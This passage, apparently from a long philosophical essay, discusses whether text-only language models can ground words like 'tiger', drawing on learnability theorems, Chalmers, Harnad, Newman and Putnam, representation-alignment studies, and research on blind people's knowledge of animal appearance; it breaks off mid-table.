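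If the limit is infinite, the learner is always told there is room, but it has to stop asking at some point. Suppose it has asked about 10, 100 and 1,000 tigers. A limit of 1,001 would have produced the same answers, so the learner would produce the same representations in both cases. But when there are 1,001 tigers, there is room if the limit is infinite and no room if it is 1,001, so the representations must be wrong in one case. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because the limit could always be one more than the largest number the learner asked about. Merrill and colleagues' own example is a short program that compares *n* with a hidden number, and they prove that no learner can emulate every version of it.

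They make no strong claims about natural language, but they expect it to be harder than code, if anything. What "that" refers to, for example, can depend on things outside the text. Text by many authors causes another difficulty. Suppose a learner can find out only whether *some* author gives two sentences the same truth value. In one case, two authors both reject "tigers live in Africa" and "tigers can't swim". In another, one of them accepts the sentence about swimming, but nothing else changes. The answer is yes in both cases, because at least one author rejects both sentences. Even an unlimited number of such answers can leave it undetermined whether anyone accepts the sentence about swimming.

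The impossibility proof depends on requiring the learner to make no mistakes for any number, however large. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has a known maximum, the learner can find the limit quickly by repeatedly halving the range. For up to a million tigers, this takes about 20 questions. We don't hold people to such a strict standard, since they understand "there is room" without knowing what would happen at every possible number.

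It is also unclear whether the proof is specific to text. A ranger who watched the reserve accept its thousandth tiger couldn't tell whether the limit was 1,001 or infinite unless someone told her. Finite evidence can't rule out every alternative, even for a learner with a camera or a body. So the theorem shows that assertions can't guarantee perfect knowledge of some languages, but it doesn't show that grounded learners have the knowledge that text-only learners lack.

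Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, study what a speaker means on a particular occasion. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, and let H measure uncertainty in bits. Then

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is how uncertain a reader is about the intended meaning after seeing only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the reader also knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes. The paper uses this to derive an upper limit on how often any system that has only the words can recover the intended meaning. Suppose "Look at the tiger" is equally likely to be about an animal, a tank, a toy or a golfer. The uncertainty is 2 bits, and no such system can be right more than 25% of the time, however much text it has learned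 from.

The same limit applies to a person who finds the sentence on a scrap of paper, and we wouldn't say that person doesn't understand English. Cheng and Cotterell's "context" also includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot usually receives as text. If the previous message was about a zoo, much of the uncertainty disappears. The result gives us good reason to expect that a text-only system will sometimes misunderstand people, but it doesn't show that the system never learned what "tiger" means.

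### The argument from the senses

Other critics start from the model and what it lacks. Chalmers reconstructs one version of their argument in order to reject it:

1. Language models lack senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. Therefore, language models don't genuinely think.

Whether language models lack senses depends on what counts as a sense. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) uses a broad definition that requires any one of input from the environment, sensory experience, or picture-like representations, so text input is enough. He adds that an image file can be written out as text, and that a powerful text-only model might process it about as well as an image model processes the original. He is tentatively inclined to count this as a kind of sensing.

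Counting any input as a sense seems too easy an answer to critics who say that models lack senses. By that standard a pocket calculator has a sense, and the critics obviously mean something more. Ordinary training text also doesn't consist of photographs written out as text. The more important question is whether thought requires senses at all.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether thought depends on the senses. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, while Descartes held that the intellect can think independently of the senses. In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in empty space with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching. Avicenna thought the man would know that he existed but would know nothing of his body. The floating man still has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers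 imagines a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never had senses and has no mental imagery.

His argument that pure thinkers are possible goes like this:

1. We can coherently imagine a pure thinker, for example an AI system that does nothing but arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes.
2. If we can coherently imagine something, it is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
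3. There is no such reason in this case.
4. Therefore, pure thinkers are possible, and thought doesn't require senses.

Chalmers thinks that a person born without any working senses would very probably never develop the ability to think, and he doesn't claim that any human has been a pure thinker. But that would be a fact about human biology, and the argument against language models depends on a claim about every possible thinker.

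The weakest step is the inference that a pure thinker is possible because we can imagine one. People who imagine a pure thinker doing arithmetic learned arithmetic with their own eyes and fingers, and they may be imagining a mind like their own without the mental images. Scientists may also discover that all thinking depends on some hidden process that requires senses, as they discovered that water is H₂O. Chalmers replies that we could then call what the AI system does "schminking", which would still be just as good as thinking in many ways. He also sees no good candidate for such a process, though he admits that his quick arguments are far from conclusive.

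### Concepts made from perception

The most developed argument comes from embodied theories of concepts. According to the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, concepts are built out of perception. Roughly, when someone thinks about a tiger, their brain partly re-enacts the states it was in when they saw one. If *all* concepts work this way, a being without senses has nothing to build them from, and a text-only model has no concepts to attach its words to.

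Chalmers replies by distinguishing the widely accepted claim that *some* concepts, such as "red", have a sensory basis from the stronger claim that all do. Only the stronger claim rules out pure thinkers. Barsalou has defended the stronger claim for people, but it is hard to see what sensory experience would make up the concept "two". Chalmers reports a current consensus that human thought uses both sensory and non-sensory representations, and that the evidence favours non-sensory ones in mathematics. He treats the claims that thought depends on having a body, on movement or on connections to the environment in the same way. He also notes that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts with no sensory basis.

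This defends pure thinkers well, but it is a weaker defence of their ability to think about tigers. An embodied theorist can concede that the concept of two doesn't require senses and still insist that "tiger" does, since it involves orange fur, stripes and a roar. Chalmers grants much of this. He accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully have the concepts of red, painful or loud. He compares such a thinker to Mary, a scientist in a philosophical thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has never seen red.

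He also thinks a pure thinker arguably couldn't fully grasp walking or dancing, or know how to ride a bicycle. He is unsure about space. A pure thinker could understand space mathematically but might lack our ordinary concept, which comes partly from seeing and moving around. It couldn't think "that one" about an animal in front of it, and it arguably couldn't have the concept of water or of Barack Obama, because it has never had any connection to either.

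Language removes some of these limits. Chalmers imagines a pure thinker that can also read and write, which makes it more like a text-only model. It could come to think about Obama by reading about him, as people do when they read about someone in a newspaper, and the same should be true of tigers. It could learn that tigers are orange and use the word "orange" correctly in conversation, but its understanding of the word would depend on people who have seen the colour.

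Even on Chalmers's view, senses matter for part of what people know about tigers. He concludes only that a lack of senses isn't enough to show that existing language models don't think; he doesn't argue that they do. This is reasonable if we accept that a system can have some of the abilities involved in thinking about tigers and lack others.

### Does meaning have to feel like something?

Some philosophers think that even a system with excellent senses would lack part of understanding. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad says that understanding includes both what a person can do, such as answering questions or picking out the right animal, and what it feels like to understand a sentence such as "The cat is on the mat". He thinks Searle's Chinese Room shows that a purely verbal program lacks this feeling, because Searle could run the program himself and notice that he didn't feel he understood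 Chinese.

A robot might recognise tigers perfectly, without ever being fooled by toys or sofas. It might also run away from real tigers, warn the villagers and talk about tigers as well as a zoologist. If it can do everything else that a person can do, it passes Harnad's T3 test, and he would count its words as grounded. But if it doesn't feel anything, then on his view it doesn't understand "That is a tiger" in the full sense. Searle's check wouldn't help here, because he can't become a robot by following a program's rules.

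This view has some intuitive appeal. People notice a difference between hearing a warning in a language they know and in one they don't, even if a friend's shout makes them run in both cases. The view also fits the idea of intrinsic meaning, because if a word has to mean something *to* the system, it is natural to think that someone must be there for it to mean something to.

But the feeling can't be what makes the word about tigers. A child who has confused tigers with leopards may feel just as sure of understanding "tiger" as a child who hasn't. The feeling isn't always present, since a sleeping zookeeper still understands the word. Someone who thinks the feeling is necessary can reply that the zookeeper would have it if she woke up and thought about tigers, but then understanding requires only the capacity for the feeling. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) goes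 further and denies that understanding language requires consciousness.

Another difficulty is that the feeling doesn't seem to do anything. Two robots could behave identically even if only one of them felt anything, and no test of their behaviour would show which one understood. Harnad accepts this, and writes that even if an all-knowing deity assured us that a robot had feelings, we still wouldn't know how or why it had them. He admits that we have no idea why understanding would require feeling as well as grounding.

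If meaning requires feeling, the problem with a text-only model isn't specifically that it learned from text. A robot with perfect eyesight could also lack feeling, and giving a model photographs of tigers might not solve the problem. Pure thinkers don't help answer this objection, because Chalmers imagines them as conscious, with experiences of thinking and reasoning. They are at most examples of thought without senses, not of thought without feeling.

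Chalmers (2023) proposed two terms in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, written for a debate. To *b-understand* is to behave as if one understands, and to *e-understand* is to have the experience of understanding. He suggested that current language models may b-understand but not e-understand, and that at some point whether they "really" understand becomes a verbal question. The tiger robot clearly b-understands "tiger". People can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as understanding, but whether the robot feels anything when it sees a tiger is a question of fact that changing the definition won't answer.

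## Whether relations among words can fix what they name

A text-only model learns how words relate to other words. McDermott renamed a few nodes in a program to see how much meaning was left. Suppose someone did the same to a whole language, replacing each English word with its own arbitrary code in every text. "Tiger" would become G1073, but G1073 would still appear near the codes for "stripes" and "deer", and in much the same kinds of sentence as the code for "lion". Could this pattern alone show that G1073 means tigers?

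Codebreakers who solve puzzles like this usually know the underlying language. According to two well-known arguments, the pattern alone can't settle what the codes name.

### Newman's spoon and Putnam's teacups

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we can infer mainly the structure of the physical world. He thought that we perceive only effects on our senses, and can work out only that their causes stand in relations with a matching pattern. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that a claim purely about structure has almost no content.

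Suppose a relation R holds between G1 and G2 and between G2 and G3, and between no other pair. (In fact it is eating, and the codes stand for tigers, deer and grass.) Now take any three things, such as the moon, a spoon and the city of Leeds. Pair them with the codes in that order, call the pairing *f*, and define a new relation

S = { (f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) is in R }

S holds between the moon and the spoon and between the spoon and Leeds, so it has the same pattern as R. The construction works for any R, however complicated, and for any collection with enough things in it. So if we know only that *some* relation among the things has this pattern, we know nothing about them except how many there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

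Nothing in the pattern marks eating as a real relation and S as a fake one, a mere list of pairs. Anyone who rejects S for being fake is therefore relying on more than structure. Newman had anticipated this objection to S.

Hilary Putnam gave a related argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), starting from whole sentences. Let π be a rule that swaps each tiger in the world with a different teacup and leaves everything else in place. We then reinterpret the language so that a name that referred to *x* now refers to π(*x*), and a predicate that applied to *x* now applies to π(*x*). "Tigers have stripes" was true because every tiger is striped. It is still true after the change, because "tiger" now applies to certain teacups, and "has stripes" applies to those same teacups, along with zebras and other striped things that π leaves in place. False sentences stay false for the same reason.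 Every sentence in the language keeps its truth value, but "tiger" no longer refers to tigers.

Adding a sentence such as "'tiger' refers to the animals that caused people to use the word" doesn't help. Putnam replied that this is just more text, and that we can reinterpret "caused" and "refers" as well. Externalists answer that the causal chain itself fixes reference, not a sentence about the chain. David Lewis suggested that some candidate referents are also more natural than others, and tigers form a more natural group than an assortment of teacups. Both answers are reasonable, but both add something to the relations among words. Newman and Putnam seem to be right that those relations alone don't fix reference. Their arguments apply equally to human languages, so they don't show that machines are worse off than people.

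### Three words and three piles of photographs

Newman could construct S easily because he chose the things first and defined the relation afterwards. This is much harder if both relations are fixed in advance and there are only a few candidates.

Suppose G1, G2 and G3 stand for "tiger", "lion" and "zebra", though we don't know this. We measure how differently people use the three codes and get distances of 2 between G1 and G2, 3 between G1 and G3, and 4 between G2 and G3. We also have three unlabelled piles of photographs, and we use a vision model to measure the distances between them. Piles A and B (tigers and lions) are 2 apart, A and C (tigers and zebras, which share stripes) are 3 apart, and B and C are 4 apart. There are six ways to pair the codes with the piles. For each pairing, we subtract each distance between piles from the corresponding distance between codes, square the differences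 and add them up.

| Piles paired with G1, G2, G3 | Mismatch when the distances are 2, 3, 4 | Mismatch when the distances are 2, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 2 |

With distances of 2, 3 and 4, only the correct pairing fits perfectly. If the 4 is changed to 3 on both sides, tigers and lions have the same position in the pattern, so swapping them causes no mismatch. A fourth category would break the tie if it were closer to one of them than to the other. If all three distances were equal, all six pairings would fit.

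Whether a pattern can pick out the right pile depends on how lopsided it is and on whether the pattern among words resembles the pattern among photographs. Researchers can test both, but the number of possible pairings grows very quickly with the number of categories. Ten categories have 3,628,800 pairings, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

### Do words and pictures share a pattern?

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Roads and Love compared concepts across text, photographs and sound. Their text vectors came from counts of which words occur near each other in 840 billion tokens of web text. They made vectors for photographs by counting which labelled objects appear together in about 9 million pictures, and did the same for about 2 million short sound clips. Within each medium, they listed the similarities between all pairs of concepts. To score a mapping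 between two media, they calculated how well the two lists agreed in rank order.

Roads and Love already knew the correct mapping, so instead of searching for the best one, they sampled up to 10,000 mappings at each level of accuracy and checked whether the more accurate ones scored higher. For text and photographs, the correlation between accuracy and score was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Adding concepts makes the score a better guide because each concept has more neighbours to set it apart, but it also makes the search much longer.

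Another measure runs from 0, when every wrong mapping beats the right one, to 1, when none does. For 10 concepts in text and photographs it was 0.50, the value expected if the two patterns were unrelated. Adding sound raised it to 0.61. In the smallest sets, words that children learn early scored 0.65, compared with 0.53 for random words. Roads and Love suggest that children may learn these words first partly because their place in the pattern is distinctive.

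Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by 0.16% on average, while swapping concepts from different groups lowered it by 1.31%. A learner who relied on this pattern would probably not confuse tigers with violins, but might well confuse them with lions.

The main weakness is that the photographs came with object labels, so the picture side was already sorted into categories. Roads and Love repeated the analysis with an image network that had learned from pixels without labels, and the alignment was still fairly good. Even then, they used ImageNet's classes to choose one photograph for each concept.

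Colour words are a simpler case. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' vectors for colour words with CIELAB, a map of colours in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. The two layouts corresponded significantly, and warm colours such as orange matched better than cool ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reproduced this and found roughly the same layout by counting which colours occur together in small photographs. The arrangement of colours is lopsided, partly because bright yellow is much lighter than bright blue. If colours instead formed a perfect circle, we could rotate it without changing any distance, and the code for "orange" would fit green just as well.

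### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed, much more broadly, that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They compared this model to Plato's ideal reality, and the training data to the shadows on the wall of his cave.

They offer three reasons to expect convergence. A network that must do many tasks has fewer workable solutions to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. Certain networks learn to make the similarity of two things equal, apart from a constant, to

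log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together. If tigers and long grass occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one photograph and one sentence, and that nothing about the event is lost in either. The probabilities are then the same for photographs as for sentences, so both networks learn the same similarities.

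Real photographs and sentences don't match one to one, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. "A tiger in long grass" describes many different photographs, and a belief in free speech is hard to show in a photograph. So the proof explains why we might expect some agreement, but not how much.

Huh and colleagues measured the agreement using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model received the pictures and a language model received the captions. For each item, they listed its ten nearest neighbours among the pictures and its ten nearest among the captions, then calculated what share of the two lists overlapped. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. But the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means 1.6 shared neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours in ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether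 this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. On several measures, networks with longer vectors look more alike even when they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deep networks more chances of a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, and counting only agreement above what the shuffled data produced.

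After this correction, the correlation between language ability and a measure of overall layout fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As models get better at language, their representations become more alike in which things are close to each other, but the trend is much weaker for how far apart things are. Shared neighbours may still be enough for matching. In the example with three words, the tiger's nearest neighbour is the lion, and the nearest neighbour of both the lion and the zebra is the tiger. Only one of the six pairings preserves all three relations.

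Even the agreement about neighbours depends on having few pictures. Among 1,024 assorted pictures, the nearest neighbour of a tiger may be a bear because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, tested in the same way, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In the paper's example, given a picture of a car and a large collection, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption naming the same model of car.

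When they always used the nearest 1% of the collection as the neighbourhood, the agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. The earlier studies' neighbourhoods were also coarse by this standard, since they contained the nearest ten out of 1,024, or about 1%. Longer captions improved the agreement up to 100–250 words. Newer language models didn't continue the upward trend when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by reasoning tests, although the trend partly continued on two of the benchmarks closer to plain text prediction.

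These results weaken the case for a single shared representation more than the case for matching nouns with sets of photographs. "Tiger" names a category rather than a pose, so matching it to photographs mostly requires coarse agreement. Koepke and colleagues also compared ImageNet's categories with each other, using the average vector for each. The correlation between vision and language was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. A correlation of 0.79 leaves a fair amount of room for confusing tigers with leopards.

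The agreement may also come partly from people, who choose what to photograph and also write the captions, so both kinds of data reflect what humans notice. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues from 58 models that the convergence is towards language, and suggests that the models are approaching the structure that language imposes on experience. It calls its account of the mechanism an interpretation, not a proof. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the patterns align but not that they converge on reality itself, and calls the Platonic version unmotivated.

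### Matching without a single labelled pair

All these tests used the correct pairs to measure agreement. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to find the pairs. They averaged a vision model's vectors for the photographs in each category and a language model's vectors for several phrases about it. Their program then looked for the pairing π that minimises

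Σ over all i, j of [ X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j)) ]²

where X contains the distances between the categories of photographs and Y the distances between the words. This is the same calculation as in the table above, with more words.

With ten categories, the program could find the best of the 3,628,800 possible pairings. Random guessing would get 10% of the categories right. The best combinations of models got 80% right on one set of photographs and 100% on another. Both sets had the same ten categories, which include deer, frogs and trucks but not tigers. DINOv2, the vision model that did best, had learned from images without captions or labels.

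The successful pairing was hard to find. In one comparison, a search method that often stopped at a fairly good fit got only 38% of the categories right, while methods that always found the best fit got 100%. This is consistent with Roads and Love's finding that, for ten concepts, score and accuracy were only weakly correlated, so a slightly better score is little evidence of a more accurate mapping.

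For larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairs to select categories whose patterns already agreed well. They could match some sets of up to about 40 categories, but accuracy fell as the sets grew. This shows that well-matched groups exist, but it doesn't show that 40 arbitrary nouns could be matched. The researchers don't expect abstract concepts to match without help, and they note that a symmetrical pattern can allow several equally good matches.

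Someone had also sorted the photographs into categories before the program averaged them. In a stricter test, Schnaus and colleagues let a standard clustering program form ten groups from unlabelled photographs, then matched those groups with words. With the best pair of models, the resulting classifier named 51.1% of the photographs correctly, which is far worse than an ordinary classifier but well above the 10% expected by chance. However, the system was given a list of ten words known to fit the photographs. A search through all English words would also have had to rule out words like "justice" and "the".

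Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, matched text with text. Different language networks turn the same passage into completely different vectors. They trained a translator on a million passages encoded by one network and a different million encoded by another. They trained it to produce vectors that were hard to tell from real ones, kept the right distances from each other, and returned to their starting points when translated back.

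For each new passage, the translator then had to produce a vector closer to the correct one than to any other in a set of 8,192. It succeeded for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair of networks, compared with about 0.01% for guessing. On medical records, which differ from its training passages, it succeeded for 1% to 100%. So a person who has a model of ordinary English can often make sense of vectors from an unknown model. But that person is in the codebreaker's situation, with English on both sides, and the translation doesn't connect any vector to an animal.

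Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024), in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, started from a beaver that people had raised indoors and that built a "dam" out of household items. Its genome can't have described those items, and Pickett and colleagues wanted to know how a designer could build in a concept without knowing what the senses will deliver. Their test used letters. A small network received about two million pictures of handwritten letters, in the order in which the letters occur in Wikipedia, with the pixels of every picture scrambled in the same way. It had no labels, but it did have a fixed table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. From its guess about one picture, it could predict the next letter:

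P(next is y) = Σ over all x of [ P(y follows x) × P(current is x) ]

For instance, *h* follows *t* about 14% of the time. Training adjusted the network so that its guess about the second picture agreed with the prediction from the first. The frequencies of letter pairs make it possible to tell *l* from *h*, which are almost equally common overall. A learner with only the frequency of each letter could swap them, just as we could swap the tiger and the lion when the distances were 2, 3 and 3.

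The network named 82% of new handwritten letters correctly, compared with 3.8% by chance. When photographs replaced the letters, with apples for *a* and beds for *f*, it named 23% correctly. A detector built on top of it to spot the sequence f-n-o-r-d was right more than 99% of the time with handwriting and 85% with photographs, compared with 50% by chance.

The table has only 26 × 26 = 676 entries and contains nothing about the shape of any letter, but with a stream of unlabelled pictures it is enough to produce a letter recogniser. In the terms used for strings earlier, the table instructs a decoder, and most of the information comes from the pictures. Recognising tigers would be harder, because the pictures of letters arrived in the same order as the text, while the scenes a person sees don't follow the order of words in a book.

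### Recovering a mapping and having one

If the matching works, an outside observer can discover which code goes with which pile of photographs, but the language model doesn't necessarily have this mapping. Schnaus and colleagues' program had vectors from both models, but neither model had access to the other's. When the program paired the word "deer" with the pile of deer photographs, no weight in the language model changed, so the model was no better at recognising deer than before.

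A system has the mapping only if it can use it, for example by producing the right word for something that is not presented in ordinary language. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this in 2022 with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had learned only from text. They showed a model a few small grids made of characters, labelled with a word such as "left", and then asked about a related word, such as "right", that was not in the examples. They did the same with colours, written as three numbers for red, green and blue. Small models mostly failed, but the largest GPT-3 model could extend the mapping to several words it had not been shown in the examples.

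A model might manage this by remembering web pages that list colour codes, so Patel and Pavlick also tested worlds where they had rotated all the directions or colours together. This keeps the relations among them but makes remembered answers wrong. The largest model did better in these worlds than in ones where the words were assigned at random, so it evidently made some use of the relations. It still needed the examples, and the grids and colour codes were also text. But here the model itself extended the mapping, without an outside program.

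Huh and colleagues claim that language models would achieve "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without any paired data. They compare this to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. They expect that the person couldn't at first, but could easily connect sight with touch after some visual experience. They likewise accept that a language model can't immediately process raw images. The shared pattern would therefore make the mapping quick to learn, but "grounding" seems too strong a word for a mapping the model hasn't learned yet.

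Even a system that has the mapping needs more than a shared pattern for its words to be about tigers. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment between two models doesn't determine what either represents. They rely on the disjunction problem. If a vision model's state stands for "tiger or photograph of a tiger", a word matched with that state is no more precise. Putnam's swap also still works if we apply it to both models at once, so that image vectors and word vectors both stand for teacups. If we object that light from tigers, not teacups, reached the camera, we are appealing to a causal chain.

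The striped reptiles on Twin Earth are a less strained example of the same point. The matching program would pair the same code with the same-looking pile of photographs on both planets, although the photographs on Twin Earth would show reptiles.

Landau and Keren recommend studying what a state does for the rest of the network, which fits theories that explain content by function. On those theories and on externalism, a text-only model's word "tiger" might already refer to tigers without any mapping to photographs, much as Putnam's "elm" referred to elms. The mapping would add the ability to recognise a tiger. An engineer could combine a camera, a vision model, a language model and a matching program in one machine, which could then look for the pile of photographs that goes with "tiger", even though nobody had labelled any photographs for it. If the patterns for tigers and lions were too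 alike, one labelled photograph might be enough to show which was which.

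## What text teaches about how tigers look

A matching program uses only the pattern of similarities among words, but text also describes tigers directly. A reader who has never seen a tiger can learn that tigers have stripes, four legs and round ears. A person or machine working from words alone might acquire facts about a tiger's appearance, a procedure for drawing one, features that help a vision system to learn, or a mechanism that finds the tiger in a picture. People describe having any of these as knowing what tigers look like, but only the last is a recogniser.

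### What people born blind know about animals

The philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone who heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat it correctly but think that "yellow" was a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested what blind people know about appearance by comparing 20 people blind from birth with 20 sighted people of similar age and education. For some tasks, they used another 35 sighted people, tested online, as a reference group.

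The participants ordered animals by size and height. They also sorted the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour or pattern. In other tasks they chose which of three animals differed most in shape, and decided whether an animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur. The 30 animals included lions, cheetahs, panthers and zebras, but not tigers.

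For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, Kim and colleagues counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile. They then correlated the two groups' results. They also compared each person with the sighted group as a whole.

| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
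| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour or pattern | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The difference between blind and sighted individuals on shape was small enough to be chance. Both groups separated birds from sea animals and land mammals, but they differed more over animals within these categories. Sorting by shape, sighted people put gorillas, bears and sloths in a different pile from pigs and sheep, while blind people tended to keep all the land mammals together. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30% said the same of elephants. Someone with this kind of knowledge could easily tell a tiger from a flamingo, but might not be able to tell it from a lion.

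### Inference, description and word counts

The obvious explanation is that blind people remember what sighted people tell them. If so, they should know most about whatever sighted people find easiest to put into words. Kim and colleagues measured this by asking participants to label their piles and calculating

D = Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where *n* is how many times people used a particular word for an animal and *N* is the total number of words they used for it. D is the chance that two words picked at random are the same. If six people say "brown" and four say "tan", D is (30 + 12) / 90, or about 0.47. That was also the sighted participants' average for colour, compared with 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. Colour was the easiest to describe, yet it was what blind people knew least about.

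Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers. This works badly for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. The best evidence comes from the task with three animals. Given a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 65% of sighted people picked the parrot as the odd shape out, while 63% of blind people picked the giraffe, the only mammal. Inference is sometimes more accurate than sight. Most sighted people said that sharks have skin, while 55% of blind people said scales, as expected for a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

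Someone who knows only that tigers are cats can likewise infer that they have fur, whiskers and a tail. They can't infer stripes, because most cats don't have them, so somebody has to mention the feature that most obviously separates tigers from lions.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that word statistics could supply much of this knowledge. They used word vectors from programs that learn to predict which words surround other words. To decide whether sharks have skin or feathers, for example, they checked whether the vector for "shark" was closer to the vector for "skin" or the one for "feathers". This method classified animals' coverings well above chance. Distances between the animals' vectors also correlated with how people sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour, though the vectors carried much less information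 about colour than about shape.

Griffin, Wahab and Newell had already proposed the hypothesis behind this result in *Distributional Learning of Appearance* (2013): words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts. Lewis and colleagues added that the vectors also reflect which animals are related. Anyone who infers an animal's appearance from its kind has to learn the kinds first, and could do so from word statistics, for example.

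In *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), the original researchers replied that they had never denied that language was an important source, but disagreed about how people use it. Blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the vectors, which also wrongly assigned feathers to goldfish. This is a good objection to those vectors as a model of human learning, but a weaker one to text as a source of knowledge, because a better learner might get more from the same text. Kim and colleagues themselves suggested that models would improve if they made inferences, such as that bears have fur because lions do.

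Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, challenged a different step. Colours may be easy to describe, but people rarely mention the usual ones. In a 750-million-word collection of subtitles, the colour that occurred most often with an animal was wrong for 23 of the 30 animals. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "grey elephant". A blind person who remembered such descriptions would do badly on colour, as the participants did. This seems to me a serious problem for the argument from ease of description, although it doesn't affect the evidence about parrots and giraffes.

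Kim and colleagues replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* (2019) that blind people still named an animal's typical colour more often than an untypical one, so they evidently weren't just counting words. A listener who hears "this crow is white" can work out that most crows aren't. The same reasoning helps with the phrase "white tiger", since white tigers presumably get attention in books and films out of proportion to their numbers.

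A sensible explanation of an animal's colour can still give the wrong colour. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott describes a 2021 study in which Judy Kim and others asked people to explain why things have the colours they do. Some blind participants said that polar bears are black because this helps them absorb heat. Polar bears have black skin under white fur, so someone who relied on this explanation to find one would look for a black animal.

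Animals may be an unusually hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind and sighted people differed most over animals, for which blind people listed fewer perceptual features. The two groups gestured about equally often for objects people can handle, such as bananas. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people also differed more when comparing a crow with a dove than when comparing a swamp with a bay. But people born blind still had brain areas specialised for living things, so poor knowledge of what a crow looks like doesn't mean that someone lacks the category.

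These studies show that people can learn a lot about appearance without sight, but not that text is enough, because blind people can also learn by touch and a text-only model has nothing comparable. Blind people have stroked cats and felt the outlines of objects, so when someone tells them that an animal has a long tail, they know by touch what "long" and "tail" mean. Locke thought this was why a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description but not its colour, and Kim and colleagues couldn't fully rule out his explanation.

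### Rating words by the senses

A more direct way to study text-only models is to give them the same questionnaires as people. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated. Some questions were about features such as how pleasant or exciting the thing is. Others were about how much people experience it through each of six senses, or through actions with body parts such as the hands or feet. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned only from text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images.

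An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives these correlations between the models' ratings and the average human ratings:

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad the thing is | Above 0.90 | Above 0.90 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
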